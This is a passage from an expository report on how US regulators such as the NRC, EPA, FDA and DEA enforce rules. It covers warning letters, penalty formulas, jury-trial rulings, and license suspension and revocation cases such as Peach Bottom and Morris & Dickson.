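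Outside experts and preset payments make punishment more certain. The firm in the earlier example would save $1 million a year by skipping a safety test, and it faced a 20 percent chance of a $2 million fine. Its expected fine was $400,000, so it skipped the test. If the firm had signed an order under which an outside expert reports to the regulator and catches nine in ten missed tests, the same $2 million payment would have an expected cost of $1.8 million, and the firm would run the test. Fixing the payment in advance also saves the agency from arguing over the amount after each breach. The arrangement depends on the expert being reliable, but the firm usually chooses and pays the expert.

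The NRC negotiates its confirmatory orders through mediation. In 2024 it settled with Curium, a maker of medical isotopes, over an accident in which a shipping cask left a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material, with a heavily contaminated component still inside. A two-day mediation in March led to the order in June. Curium's commitments in the order are binding because the NRC can fine a firm for violating an order, and the agency's regional office has to check that Curium carries them out.

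Mistras Group's settlement is harder to reconcile with the NRC's policy that it "cannot tolerate willful violations". A one-day mediation ended the case over Mistras's falsified certificates with enforceable commitments but no citation or penalty. Willful violations don't qualify for the route by which small violations go uncited, but a firm can still negotiate a settlement. Because the case ended without a citation, other suppliers have no formal finding to learn from, and may conclude that they can settle a falsification case on easy terms.

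The NRC defends such settlements by saying they bring broader corrections. Outsiders can't easily test this because nobody sees what corrections the NRC would have won by issuing a notice and a fine.

A negotiated decree can also change the behavior of firms that never signed it. The EPA requires contractors who renovate homes built before 1978 to hold a lead-safety certificate, because sanding and scraping old paint spreads lead dust. After the EPA took enforcement action against Home Depot and Lowe's, which send contractors to customers' homes, both retailers signed consent decrees and set up programs to check that those contractors were certified. Home Depot also paid a $20.75 million penalty and now screens its contractors electronically. The decrees therefore affect many small contractors whom EPA inspectors would probably never visit.

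### What a warning should say

*Sending a Message* (Short, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare randomized trial, in that same lead-paint program, of how a regulator should word its warnings. It describes an agency with very little capacity to punish. The EPA carried out just over 1,100 lead-paint inspections a year nationwide, covering less than 0.5 percent of renovators. In California, only about 3 percent of the contractors likely to need a certificate had one. The maximum penalty was $40,576 per violation. Even if every uncertified contractor the EPA inspected had paid that for one violation, the expected cost of ignoring the rule would have been only about $200 a year.

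The researchers sampled 25,000 Californian contractors without a current certificate and randomly divided them into five groups of 5,000. In January 2023 the EPA wrote to four of the groups, in English and Spanish, and sent the fifth nothing. One group got a plain letter that explained the rule and how to obtain a certificate, and mentioned possible penalties without stressing them. The other three got the same letter with a different passage added. The first passage warned that the EPA gave priority to inspecting uncertified firms and that "many of those inspected end up having to pay penalties". The second said that Home Depot hired only certified firms for work on older homes. The third described what lead does to children and adults and appealed to the contractor's responsibility for the community. Four months later, 736 contractors had become certified.

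| Letter | Certified, whole group | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of inspection | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Plain information | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Moral appeal | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Business opportunity | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| No letter | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Getting any letter made the largest difference. The plain letter brought in about 38 more contractors per thousand than no letter, and adding a threat brought in roughly eight more, all of them contractors who had never held a certificate. Among contractors whose certificates had lapsed, the threat made no measurable difference compared with the plain letter, while the moral appeal and the business pitch both did worse. The business pitch also did worse than the plain letter among those who had never held a certificate.

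Short and colleagues take these results as evidence against the advice to keep punishment in the background. They are right that threats did not alienate people who had complied before, a risk that worries Ayres and Braithwaite. The trial is a weaker test of responsive regulation as a whole. The plain letter kept punishment in the background, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, and produced most of the effect. Nobody received a friendly first letter followed by a stern second one, so the trial cannot show what escalation would have added.

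The outcome was also easy to change, because contractors apply for a certificate by filling in an online form and attesting that employees have the right training. A certified contractor may still scrape lead paint carelessly. More than 95 percent of the contractors who got the threatening letter were still uncertified four months later, although some may not have needed a certificate. Results from small building firms in California may not carry over to large companies with legal departments, which already know the regulator is watching them.

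### Warnings with no next step

The threatening letter worked even though the EPA had no plans to inspect anyone more often. Three-quarters of the new certificates came within a month of the letters' arrival. Short and colleagues suspect that the letter startled contractors who had assumed the agency was unaware of them, and they accept that the effect may fade once contractors learn that no inspections follow. If an agency sent the same letter every year, recipients would learn to ignore it.

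*Competing Visions* (Rechtschaffen 2000) describes state environmental agencies in the 1990s that favored advice and cooperation over penalties, while the EPA still favored deterrence. This was something close to an experiment, but it had no control group. An Ohio official said his agency was "not an enforcement agency", and Virginia's natural resources secretary told Congress that enforcement action meant failure. The states had a serious argument that helping a violator fix a problem could be faster and cheaper than suing, and that frightened firms withheld useful information.

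But the states were also cutting back on inspections, without which an agency cannot know whether its advice has worked. By the EPA's very rough figures, state inspections under the main hazardous waste law fell by half between 1996 and 1998. A 1998 audit found that more than a third of New Mexico's major sources of air pollution had not been inspected in seven years. A plant that has gone that long without an inspection has little reason to respond to a warning, however it is worded.

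Warnings can also accumulate at an agency that inspects constantly. The NRC watches for habits that recur across many small findings at a reactor, such as careless work or a failure to fix known problems. If careless work contributes to at least 20 findings in a year, or poor problem-fixing to at least 12, officials mention the pattern in a letter to the operator. They review the findings twice a year and open a formal issue if the same pattern appears at three reviews in a row. If the issue persists, they can ask for an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture. If it continues after that, senior officials may ask to meet the company's board. About two years can pass between the first letter and that meeting, and none of these steps moves the reactor to another column.

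The mild response is understandable, since each underlying finding may be trivial and nobody would shut a reactor over twenty trivial mistakes. White findings are more serious, but the 2026 changes weakened the response to repeated ones too. Before, an operator that kept receiving white findings could be moved to column 3, where the regional administrator would step in. Now each one brings another inspection and another meeting at the same level until a problem is rated yellow. Staff can widen the inspection of an operator that does not act, but they no longer have to escalate because white findings recur.

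The NRC justifies the change by arguing that several problems of low significance do not amount to one of moderate significance. That may well be true of the danger on a given day. But a responsive regulator also needs to know whether the operator is heeding its warnings, and repeated white findings are some of the best evidence it has.

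## How civil penalties are set

A regulator can fine a firm that ignores its warnings, or one whose violation is too serious for a warning. Agencies set the fine in different ways. The NRC starts from the kind of licensee and the severity of the violation, while the EPA starts from the money the violator saved by not complying.

### The NRC's four questions

The NRC considers a penalty for every violation at Levels I to III. The table that the NRC (2024) published in January 2024 lists starting amounts of $360,000 for a power reactor, $90,000 for a large manufacturer of radioactive products, $36,000 for a firm that X-rays welds and $18,000 for a hospital or doctor's office. The base penalty is the full amount for a Level I violation, 80 percent of it for Level II and 50 percent for Level III. A Level III violation by a hospital or doctor's office therefore has a base penalty of $9,000, which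 is why that figure appears so often in the NRC's records.

Staff then ask four questions from the 2020 edition of the NRC's policy. The NRC (2026) mentions no change to them in its summary of the February 2026 revision.

1. **Has the licensee had another escalated action recently?** Staff look back two years, or over the period between the last two inspections if that is longer. If they find nothing and the violation is a non-willful Level III, they skip the second question.
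2. **Does the licensee deserve credit for finding the problem?** It normally does if it found the problem before anything went wrong, even if it had missed earlier chances. If an NRC inspector found it, staff ask whether the licensee should have noticed sooner, as it should with a valve visibly out of position. If an accident revealed it, they ask how easy it was to discover and whether the licensee was looking.
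3. **Did the licensee correct the problem promptly and fully?** The repair has to deal with the cause and cover every similar site the licensee runs. A licensee normally loses this credit if the NRC had to push it into a thorough repair.
4. **Should the NRC use its discretion?** Staff can raise or lower the result if it does not reflect the circumstances.

Leaving discretion aside, there are only three possible outcomes: nothing, the base penalty or twice the base penalty.

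| Case | Good correction | Poor correction |
|---|---|---|
| Non-willful Level III, no recent escalated action | Nothing | Base |
| Level I or II, willful, or recent escalated action; credit for finding it | Nothing | Base |
| Level I or II, willful, or recent escalated action; no credit for finding it | Base | Twice base |

A licensee that corrects its mistakes badly therefore always pays something. One that finds and fixes them usually pays nothing, however serious they were.

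### A hospital and a reactor

Suppose an NRC inspector finds that a hospital has let untrained staff handle radioactive medicines, and the NRC rates this a non-willful Level III violation. The hospital has a clean record, so it pays nothing if it retrains everybody quickly and $9,000 if it does not. A year later, the inspector finds another Level III violation, which the hospital should have noticed itself. The first violation now counts against the hospital, so it pays $9,000 even if it corrects the problem well and $18,000 if it does not.

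Real penalties fit this arithmetic. In March 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed $14,400 against Saint Francis Medical Center in Missouri over a medical treatment, the Level II base for a hospital. That December it proposed $72,000 against Curium, the Level II base for a large manufacturer. Other totals combine several penalties. In a letter about an employee's deliberate misconduct, the NRC grouped two violations because one had led to the other, treated a third separately, and considered a $9,000 base for each of the two resulting items. The NRC (2025) also proposed $36,000 against Metro Cardiovascular Diagnostics, a Missouri clinic, for falsification, which is what two Level III items would total if the NRC doubled the $9,000 base for each.

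Suppose a supervisor at a reactor signs for fire patrols that nobody made, and NRC investigators discover it. The NRC rates the violation Level III because it is willful, and gives the company no credit for finding it because the investigators did. The company pays $180,000 if it corrects the problem well and $360,000 if it does not. Southern Nuclear paid nothing for the falsified surveys at its Hatch plant, so the NRC must have credited it for both finding and correcting the problem, or used its discretion.

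The formula works less well for the worst violations because the law caps the penalty. NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) confirms that the maximum remains $372,240 per violation per day. It normally rises with inflation, but a government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the price data for October 2025. A Level I violation at a reactor has a base penalty of $360,000. For a one-day violation, doubling the base would give $720,000, but the NRC can charge only $372,240. A company that neither found nor fixed the violation would therefore pay only $12,240 more than one that did either.

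The NRC can avoid this problem by counting each day as a separate violation if the licensee knew of a violation at Level III or above and had a clear opportunity to correct it. A violation lasting a year could then cost the licensee up to about $136 million. But staff must consult the commissioners before proposing daily penalties, and the penalty totals in recent annual reports are far smaller.

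The NRC doesn't do these calculations for most reactor violations, because it normally considers a fine for a color-graded finding only if the violation had actual consequences. Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks corporate penalties, lists larger fines of $606,942 in 2020 and $303,471 in 2021 against the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company.

### Why the NRC does not fine firms out of business

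The NRC's rule is to use orders rather than fines when it wants to close a firm, so it sets fines by considering the gravity of the violation first and the licensee's ability to pay second. This is partly why the base penalty for a reactor is twenty times that for a hospital.

This division of labor is sensible because a clinic might pay a crushing fine by cutting its safety staff, and a fine that bankrupted the clinic would end its license without anyone deciding that the clinic was unfit to hold it. However, the rule also keeps fines too small to deter a firm that stands to save a lot of money. The firm in the earlier example saves $1 million a year by skipping a safety test and has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, so the largest NRC penalty for one violation on one day would have an expected cost of only about $74,000.

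The NRC sets penalties differently when it suspects that a violation was profitable. If a company willfully operates without a required license to save money, the penalty can reach three times the base. For radioactive sources that licensees lose or dump, the NRC has set base penalties at roughly three times the average cost of legal disposal. A company that dumps a source to save the disposal cost therefore loses money on average if its chance of getting caught is more than one in three. Disposal costs change, so these amounts can go out of date. Morgan Lewis reports that the commissioners have authorized more flexibility in adjusting certain base penalties.

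### How the EPA takes back the savings

The EPA applies the same idea much more widely. It wants a violator to end up worse off than a competitor that obeyed the law. Under a policy it adopted in 1984, it calculates

penalty = economic benefit + gravity

and then adjusts the gravity part for factors such as willfulness, past violations and cooperation. Economic benefit is what the firm gained by not complying. Gravity reflects how serious the violation was, including the harm it did or risked and how long it lasted.

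A firm can gain by delaying a cost or by avoiding it. A firm that installs a filter late has the use of the money in the meantime, and if it never hires workers to run the filter, it keeps their wages permanently. The EPA uses a computer model called BEN to estimate both gains, with interest up to the date the firm pays the penalty.

Suppose a factory installs a $2 million filter three years late, avoiding running costs of $200,000 a year during the delay, and money is worth 8 percent a year to the factory. This example leaves out taxes and inflation, which BEN includes.

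- The delay was worth $2 million × (1.08³ − 1), or about $519,000.
- The avoided running costs, with interest, were worth $200,000 × (1.08² + 1.08 + 1), or about $649,000.

The economic benefit is about $1.17 million. If the EPA adds $300,000 for the gravity of the violation, the penalty is about $1.47 million. The Clean Air Act allows more than $100,000 for each day of violation, so the penalty is within the legal maximum. But without going to court, the EPA can impose penalties under the act only up to a cap, which Congress set at $200,000 before adjustments for inflation, and only for violations that began within the past year. It can exceed these limits if the Justice Department agrees, but a case this large would normally go to court.

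The EPA's method stops a firm from profiting once it is caught, but firms that escape detection keep their savings. The factory gains $1.17 million for certain and risks losing $1.47 million, so it does better to delay unless it thinks the chance of getting caught is at least 80 percent. To deter a firm that cares only about money, the gravity part must be at least (1 − p)/p times the benefit, where p is the chance of detection. If p is 20 percent, the gravity part must be at least four times the benefit, or about $4.7 million here.

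The EPA's method fixes a weakness in the NRC's, which can let a violator keep most or all of what it saved by breaking the rules. Suppose a hospital saves $100,000 by leaving its radiation safety post empty for a year. The NRC might fine it $9,000, or nothing if it fills the post promptly. Under the EPA's method, the penalty would start at $100,000. A firm that discovers its own violation through a systematic audit, discloses it promptly and meets the EPA's other conditions can avoid the entire gravity part of the penalty, but the EPA can still collect the economic benefit. The NRC's credits for good conduct, by contrast, can reduce the whole penalty to zero, which lets the firm keep its savings.

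The NRC's table is quick to use and hard to dispute, whereas a firm can argue with the EPA over what a filter would have cost and what interest rate to apply. The EPA's approach also adds little when a dangerous violation is cheap to avoid. The supervisor who signed for fire patrols that never took place may have saved the company only a few hours' wages, so almost the whole penalty would have to come from gravity. A regulator could reasonably use both methods, setting the penalty from a gravity table but never below the estimated savings.

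### Missing and borrowed penalties in drug law

Congress lets the FDA fine drug companies only for particular violations, such as misleading consumer advertisements or breaches of the special safety programs that some risky medicines require. The FDA cannot impose a civil penalty on a drug maker for running a dirty factory, however long the problem lasts. It can impose civil penalties on medical device makers more generally.

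Other payments partly fill the gap. The FDA and the Justice Department can demand money in a consent decree, usually the profits from the affected products. In 2002 Schering-Plough agreed to pay $500 million over manufacturing failures at its plants in New Jersey and Puerto Rico. The Justice Department can also use the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who cheat the government, by arguing that public health programs paid for substandard medicines. In 2010 GlaxoSmithKline paid $600 million to settle civil claims and $150 million to settle criminal charges over its plant at Cidra, Puerto Rico.

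Neither substitute works like an ordinary fine. A consent decree requires a lawsuit or the threat of one, and any payment under it must rest on a court's power to restrain violations. The Supreme Court weakened that legal basis in 2021, when it ruled that similar words in another statute did not let the Federal Trade Commission recover money. The False Claims Act applies only if somebody made a false claim for public money, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held that breaking manufacturing rules did not by itself make a claim for an approved drug false. As a result, a drug maker with a moderately serious problem may get only a warning letter, while one with a very serious problem may pay hundreds of millions. This is close to what Scott calls a broken pyramid. The FDA can partly fill the gap by refusing to approve new products from the plant, which may cost the firm more than a fine would.

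The DEA is better equipped, though it still depends on the courts. The Controlled Substances Act allows penalties of up to $25,000 for most violations, $10,000 for many record-keeping and reporting failures, and $100,000 for some failures by opioid manufacturers and distributors, before adjustments for inflation. These amounts are small for a national wholesaler, but prosecutors can count every order or prescription as a separate violation. At $10,000 each, 15,000 unreported suspicious orders could cost $150 million.

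### The right to a jury

That dependence on the courts has become an advantage. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that common-law courts traditionally heard. The Court reasoned that penalties designed to punish belonged in those courts, and that securities fraud closely resembled common-law fraud. It recognized an exception for "public rights", which covers matters such as immigration and tax collection, but declined to extend it to securities fraud. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could call more than 200 statutes into question.

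The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) limited the effect of *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), which had given defendants a right to a jury trial when the agency seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. Both companies paid and then argued in the appeals courts that they should have had a jury trial. AT&T won and Verizon lost, so the Supreme Court took up the question.

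The Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by 8 to 1. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC's orders survived because they do not oblige anyone to pay. If a company refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury can then decide the whole case without deferring to the FCC. Until the company pays or loses that trial, no interest builds up, and the FCC cannot use the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The carriers objected that no company wants to defy its main regulator. Chief Justice Roberts answered that criminal defendants face equally hard choices when they decide whether to plead guilty. Justice Thomas agreed on the jury question but would have given the carriers their money back, because they had paid in the belief that they had to.

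On this reasoning, the EPA's in-house penalties look the most open to challenge of the four agencies'. Under the Clean Air Act, a firm that does not pay a final penalty owes interest and a further 10 percent each quarter. If the government sues to collect, the firm cannot contest whether it deserved the penalty. The EPA's best defense is the public rights exception. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court had earlier applied it to statutory standards that resembled no common-law claim, and many pollution rules are technical standards of that kind. The FDA's in-house penalties for device makers are also binding, so they face a similar risk.

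The NRC's position is less clear. It imposes penalties by its own order but must ask the Attorney General to sue if a licensee does not pay. The Atomic Energy Act does not specify whether a jury would then decide the facts afresh, although a neighboring section on the Energy Department's nuclear contractors does provide for a fresh court hearing. If courts read the NRC's section the same way, its penalties are probably safe. If they don't, the NRC will have to rely on the public rights exception too. The DEA's penalties are least at risk, since its penalty cases already go to court.

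A penalty that survives this way may be slower and weaker. Firms now know they can ignore an FCC fine until the Justice Department sues, and the department may decide a small case is not worth its time. Even without a legal fight, small penalties can take months. The NRC proposed a $36,000 penalty against Metro Cardiovascular in July 2025, received no answer, and did not order the clinic to pay until March 2026, according to the agency's *In the Matter of Metro Cardiovascular Diagnostics Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2026). Congress could let agencies bring their own suits, or let firms choose between an agency hearing and a jury.

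### Whether small fines matter

A $9,000 fine means almost nothing to a large hospital, and TVA's $606,942 fine was a tiny fraction of its roughly $10 billion in annual revenue. A large reactor can lose more in sales in a one-day shutdown than the NRC can charge for a day's violation. Percentage caps, such as the EU AI Act's share of worldwide turnover, at least rise with the company's size.

Small fines may even make behavior worse. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centers that began charging parents a small fine for picking up their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care. The finding may apply only partly to regulators, because the parents faced no threat of anything worse, while a licensee that pays a small fine knows that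 the regulator can impose much harsher sanctions next time.

The case for small fines is that they are public and go on the licensee's record. The NRC issues a press release naming the licensee, so a hospital's patients and board can learn of a $14,400 fine when they might not hear of a technical notice. The fine also shows other licensees that the agency is willing to act. Once a licensee has an escalated action on its record, the NRC treats its next violation more severely.

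But the NRC counts escalated notices as part of that record even if they carry no fine, so the record is a better explanation of why formal findings matter than of why a $9,000 fine does. Findings also have to be usable later to have this effect. A regulator with penalties like the FCC's cannot hold an unpaid order against a firm until it wins in court or the firm pays, so the firm could commit another violation before the first one counts. Such a regulator needs a way to formally establish violations that is separate from the fine.

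In 2008 the drug wholesaler McKesson paid $13.25 million to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders of controlled drugs, and it promised to do better. The Justice Department later alleged that over the next five years McKesson handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado and reported 16 as suspicious. McKesson had revenue of over $100 billion a year, so it could easily absorb the first payment, and it evidently did not change enough. But the 2008 settlement helped the government argue that McKesson knew its duties. In 2017 the company paid $150 million and agreed to suspend its registrations at several distribution centers.

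## How a license is suspended or revoked

McKesson suspended its registrations by agreement. If a firm refuses to agree, federal law often gives it a chance to comply before the agency begins proceedings.

### The second chance in section 558(c)

Section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, sets the general rule. An agency that wants to withdraw, suspend or revoke a license must first tell the licensee in writing what conduct may justify the action. It must also give the licensee a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the conduct was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

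If the construction firm with the soil-density gauge missed leak tests because nobody kept track of the dates, the NRC must give it notice and time to catch up before moving to revoke its license. If the firm's manager forged the test forms, the NRC can start revocation proceedings right away. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a presumption in favor of persuasion as good policy, and Congress has made it a legal duty when a license is at stake.

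The public interest exception is worded so loosely that an agency can invoke it for almost any revocation. A cautious agency will often send the notice anyway, because a court might later decide that the exception did not apply.

Section 558(c) does not require a hearing, but other laws do, and the Constitution sets a minimum. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a harness-racing trainer's license without a prior hearing after his horse tested positive for a stimulant, but had to give him a prompt hearing afterwards.

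The section also covers renewals. If a licensee applies on time, a license for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides. This protects firms from losing a license because officials are slow, but it also lets a firm operate for years on outdated terms.

Each agency has its own test for acting before a hearing.

| License | What allows action before a hearing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
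| NRC license | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was willful | Senior NRC officials |
| DEA registration | Imminent danger to public health or safety | The DEA's administrator |
| FDA approval of an ordinary medicine | Imminent hazard to public health | The secretary of health, who cannot delegate the decision |
| FDA license for a vaccine or other biologic | Grounds for revocation and a danger to health | The FDA |
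| Pollution permit | No general power to suspend; the EPA uses emergency orders or goes to court | The EPA or a judge |

### Demands and orders at the NRC

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, gives the NRC broad grounds to revoke a license. The agency may do so for a violation, a material false statement in the application, or any condition that would have justified refusing the license. A licensee can therefore lose its license for dishonesty or incompetence even if it has broken no specific rule.

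Staff who are not yet sure of the facts can send a demand for information. Under the eCFR's *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order, or for Modification, Suspension, or Revocation*, the demand sets out the suspected violations or hazards, and the licensee normally has 20 days to admit or deny each one under oath. The commissioners decided that a demand does not require a hearing because, unlike an order, it does not itself affect the license (Chilk, *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders*).

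The NRC then issues an order, or starts with one if its staff already know enough. The order states the violations or hazards and the action the NRC proposes. The licensee again normally has 20 days to answer under oath, and it can demand a hearing. A licensee that consents to the order gives up its rights to a hearing and to challenge the order in court.

A licensee can ask the presiding officer, who hears the case, to lift an order's immediate effect, but the licensee must produce evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC staff have five days to reply. They must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order, which is much easier than proving the whole case. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) clarified this division of the burden of proof.

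The presiding officer cannot suspend the order while considering the request. Even if the officer rules for the licensee, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide what to do, so a plant can remain shut.

These rules make sense for a reactor, because a mistaken shutdown mostly loses money, while letting an unsafe reactor run could cause an accident. They are harsher on a small firm that X-rays welds. Such a firm could do much less harm, but a few weeks without income could put it out of business before anyone hears its defense.

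Outsiders can also ask the NRC to suspend or revoke a license. The responsible director must either start proceedings or explain in writing why not. If the director refuses, the commissioners have 25 days to review the decision on their own initiative, but the NRC will not accept an appeal from the person who asked. This falls well short of tripartism, in which a public interest group could bring the case itself.

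### Peach Bottom

On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. An NRC investigator interviewed people throughout the weekend and, according to an internal NRC memo, found an immediate safety concern. On March 31 the agency ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already down for refueling.

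The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that operators and shift supervisors had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, especially on the night shift. Managers had either condoned this or should have known about it. According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), the order also listed earlier lapses at the plant in the 1980s, several of which had already led to fines. The NRC had thus tried milder sanctions before it took away permission to operate.

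The NRC's later *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency shut the plant because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run it safely. The agency did not have to show that a sleeping operator had caused an accident. The NRC's template for immediately effective orders uses the same reasoning. The official signing the order states that he or she lacks this assurance, and separately finds that the matter is serious enough for the order to take effect immediately.

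The order set no end date. Before asking to restart either unit, the company had to submit a detailed plan for complying with NRC requirements. Two years after the shutdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order because the staff had concluded that the company had dealt with the root causes. The company had replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. Twenty-four of the 39 control room operators had been there at the time of the shutdown, and all had been retrained.

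The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement electricity and its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in NRC history. The entire fine equaled only half a percent of that total. Suspending the license therefore cost the company far more than any fine the NRC's penalty table allowed.

A suspension hurts the owner less, and customers more, when customers pay for the replacement power. Philadelphia Electric was a regulated monopoly and could ordinarily pass its fuel and power costs on to customers. Pennsylvania law barred it from doing so when imprudent management had caused the outage, and the state's utility commission required the company to show that customers should pay. The commission had already removed $5.9 million in replacement costs for April 1987. At that rate, two years of replacement power would have cost about $140 million.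 The company promised not to charge customers for replacement power that it needed solely because of the NRC's order.

### Immediate suspension at the DEA

The DEA begins a revocation by sending an order to show cause, in which it sets out its allegations and calls on the registrant to explain why the registration should not be revoked. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends an outcome, and the DEA's administrator decides. Grounds for revocation include a false application, a drug felony, the loss of a state license, and conduct that makes the registration inconsistent with the public interest. If there is an imminent danger to public health or safety, the administrator can suspend the registration when sending the order.

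Until 2016 the statute did not define imminent danger. That year the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act defined it as "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse would occur if the DEA did not suspend the registration immediately. The Act also let registrants respond to an order to show cause with a corrective action plan, which the DEA must consider before continuing the case.

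The new definition is a poor fit for drug wholesalers. A wholesaler that ignores suspicious orders is further removed from an overdose than a pharmacy that sells opioids to addicts, and the DEA may have only months-old sales records to show what the wholesaler has been doing. John Mulrooney, the DEA's own chief administrative law judge, argued that the act made it nearly impossible to suspend a wholesaler immediately. Supporters replied that companies deserved a clear standard and that abrupt suspensions could cut off patients with legitimate prescriptions. The DEA's use of immediate suspensions had been falling for several years before Congress passed the act, so the act cannot be the only reason for the agency's caution.

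The DEA tried again on May 2, 2018, when it sent an order to show cause and an immediate suspension to Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana wholesaler, according to its *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023). A federal judge temporarily blocked the suspension within days, and the DEA withdrew it. The company kept shipping controlled drugs while the slower revocation case continued.

That case, which concerned sales of oxycodone and hydrocodone between 2014 and 2018, took five years. *It's (Apparently) Never Too Late*, by the law firm Quarles, reports that the administrative law judge recommended revocation in August 2019 but the administrator did not issue the final order until May 2023. The FDA Law Blog's *Another Mystery Solved* questions whether it was reasonable to revoke a registration after letting the company use it for so long, during which it could have shown that its reforms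 worked. This is a strong objection, and the DEA is largely to blame for it. No rule sets a deadline for the administrator's decision, so a firm with good lawyers may lose its registration over conduct from many years before.

Even then, the company kept operating. The DEA's final orders usually take effect 30 days after publication, but Morris & Dickson asked for at least 90 to 120 days. In the DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Order* (2023), the administrator gave it 90, mentioning the time its customers and their patients might need to find new suppliers and the possibility of a settlement. The company also appealed, and Quarles' *It's (Apparently) Never Too Late Part II* describes how the appeals court suspended the revocation while it considered the case.

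The two sides settled early in 2024. The DEA (2024) announced that Morris & Dickson had admitted wrongdoing, surrendered one of its two registrations, forfeited $19 million and accepted five years of heightened reporting. According to PBS's *DEA reverses decision stripping drug distributor of licenses for fueling opioid crisis* (2024), the company had about $4 billion in yearly revenue, so the payment was less than half a percent of one year's sales.

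The settlement still brought in a payment that the DEA could not have imposed in its own proceedings, as Mondaq's *DEA Reaches $19 Million Administrative Settlement for Controlled Substances Act Violations* points out. The threat of revocation made the company agree. But the settlement came almost six years after the first order, on terms the DEA might have obtained much earlier, and other wholesalers could see how long a determined firm can hold out.

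The DEA can complete a revocation against a smaller wholesaler. In 2015 it revoked the registration of Masters Pharmaceutical, an Ohio company that had failed to report suspicious orders, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision two years later.

### Withdrawing a medicine or vaccine

The FDA approves individual products, so it can withdraw approval from one product at a time. It must withdraw approval if new evidence shows that a medicine is unsafe, if there is no longer substantial evidence that the medicine works, or if the application contained an untrue statement of material fact. It may also withdraw approval if the factory is inadequate and the company fails to fix it within a reasonable time after written notice, much like the second chance in section 558(c). The company can ask for a hearing before any of these withdrawals takes effect.

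The ordinary route can be slow even if the company has done nothing wrong. In October 2020 the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had found no benefit. The FDA made its final decision in April 2023, and the drug stayed on sale in the meantime. More often a company withdraws a product voluntarily when the FDA asks, since it has little to gain from arguing in public over whether its drug is dangerous.

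The secretary of health can suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug presents an imminent hazard, with an expedited hearing afterwards. Phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood, is apparently the only drug suspended this way. The FDA had already begun an ordinary withdrawal in 1977 when a consumer group petitioned for faster action. Secretary Joseph Califano suspended the approval that July, but he allowed about 90 days for doctors to move patients to other treatments. Only the secretary can use this power, so a political appointee who oversees the whole health department has to take personal responsibility for a decision about one drug, which may partly explain why suspension has been so rare.

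Vaccines and other biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms or their products, have separate licenses that the FDA can suspend more easily. In August 2025 it immediately suspended the license for Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, citing serious reactions that included hospitalizations. Earlier that month the agency had lifted a recommended pause in giving the vaccine to people aged 60 and over, so its maker, the French company Valneva, had little warning. European regulators kept the vaccine available.

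Valneva had not been accused of breaking any rule. The FDA can use its immediate powers over a product when the product is dangerous, regardless of fault, so it can act without first proving misconduct. For the same reason, these powers are a weak way to punish a firm. If a drug maker runs a factory badly but its product is safe and effective, the FDA is more likely to refuse to approve its new medicines, ban imports from the plant, or seek an injunction.

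### Pollution permits and federal contracts

The EPA can terminate a water discharge permit that it issued if the holder breaks the terms, conceals relevant facts or endangers health or the environment. Terminating a state-issued permit takes longer. If the EPA thinks a state should terminate a factory's air permit, it notifies the state, which has 90 days to propose a response. The EPA reviews the proposal and can object, and the state then gets more time to resolve the objection. The EPA can terminate the permit itself only after that, and it must first offer the firm a hearing.

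The EPA rarely needs to end a permit, because its other sanctions usually take less effort. Ending a permit would also close the whole factory, even if the pollution came from one faulty pipe that an injunction could close.

The loss of government business is a more usable threat. When a firm is convicted of certain offenses under the Clean Water Act or the Clean Air Act, the facility where the violation happened automatically becomes ineligible for federal contracts until the EPA certifies that the firm has corrected the cause. The EPA can also suspend or debar a whole company from federal contracts at its discretion, as it did with BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. These measures matter greatly to a company that sells fuel to the military but hardly at all to one with no government customers, while a license requirement applies to both.

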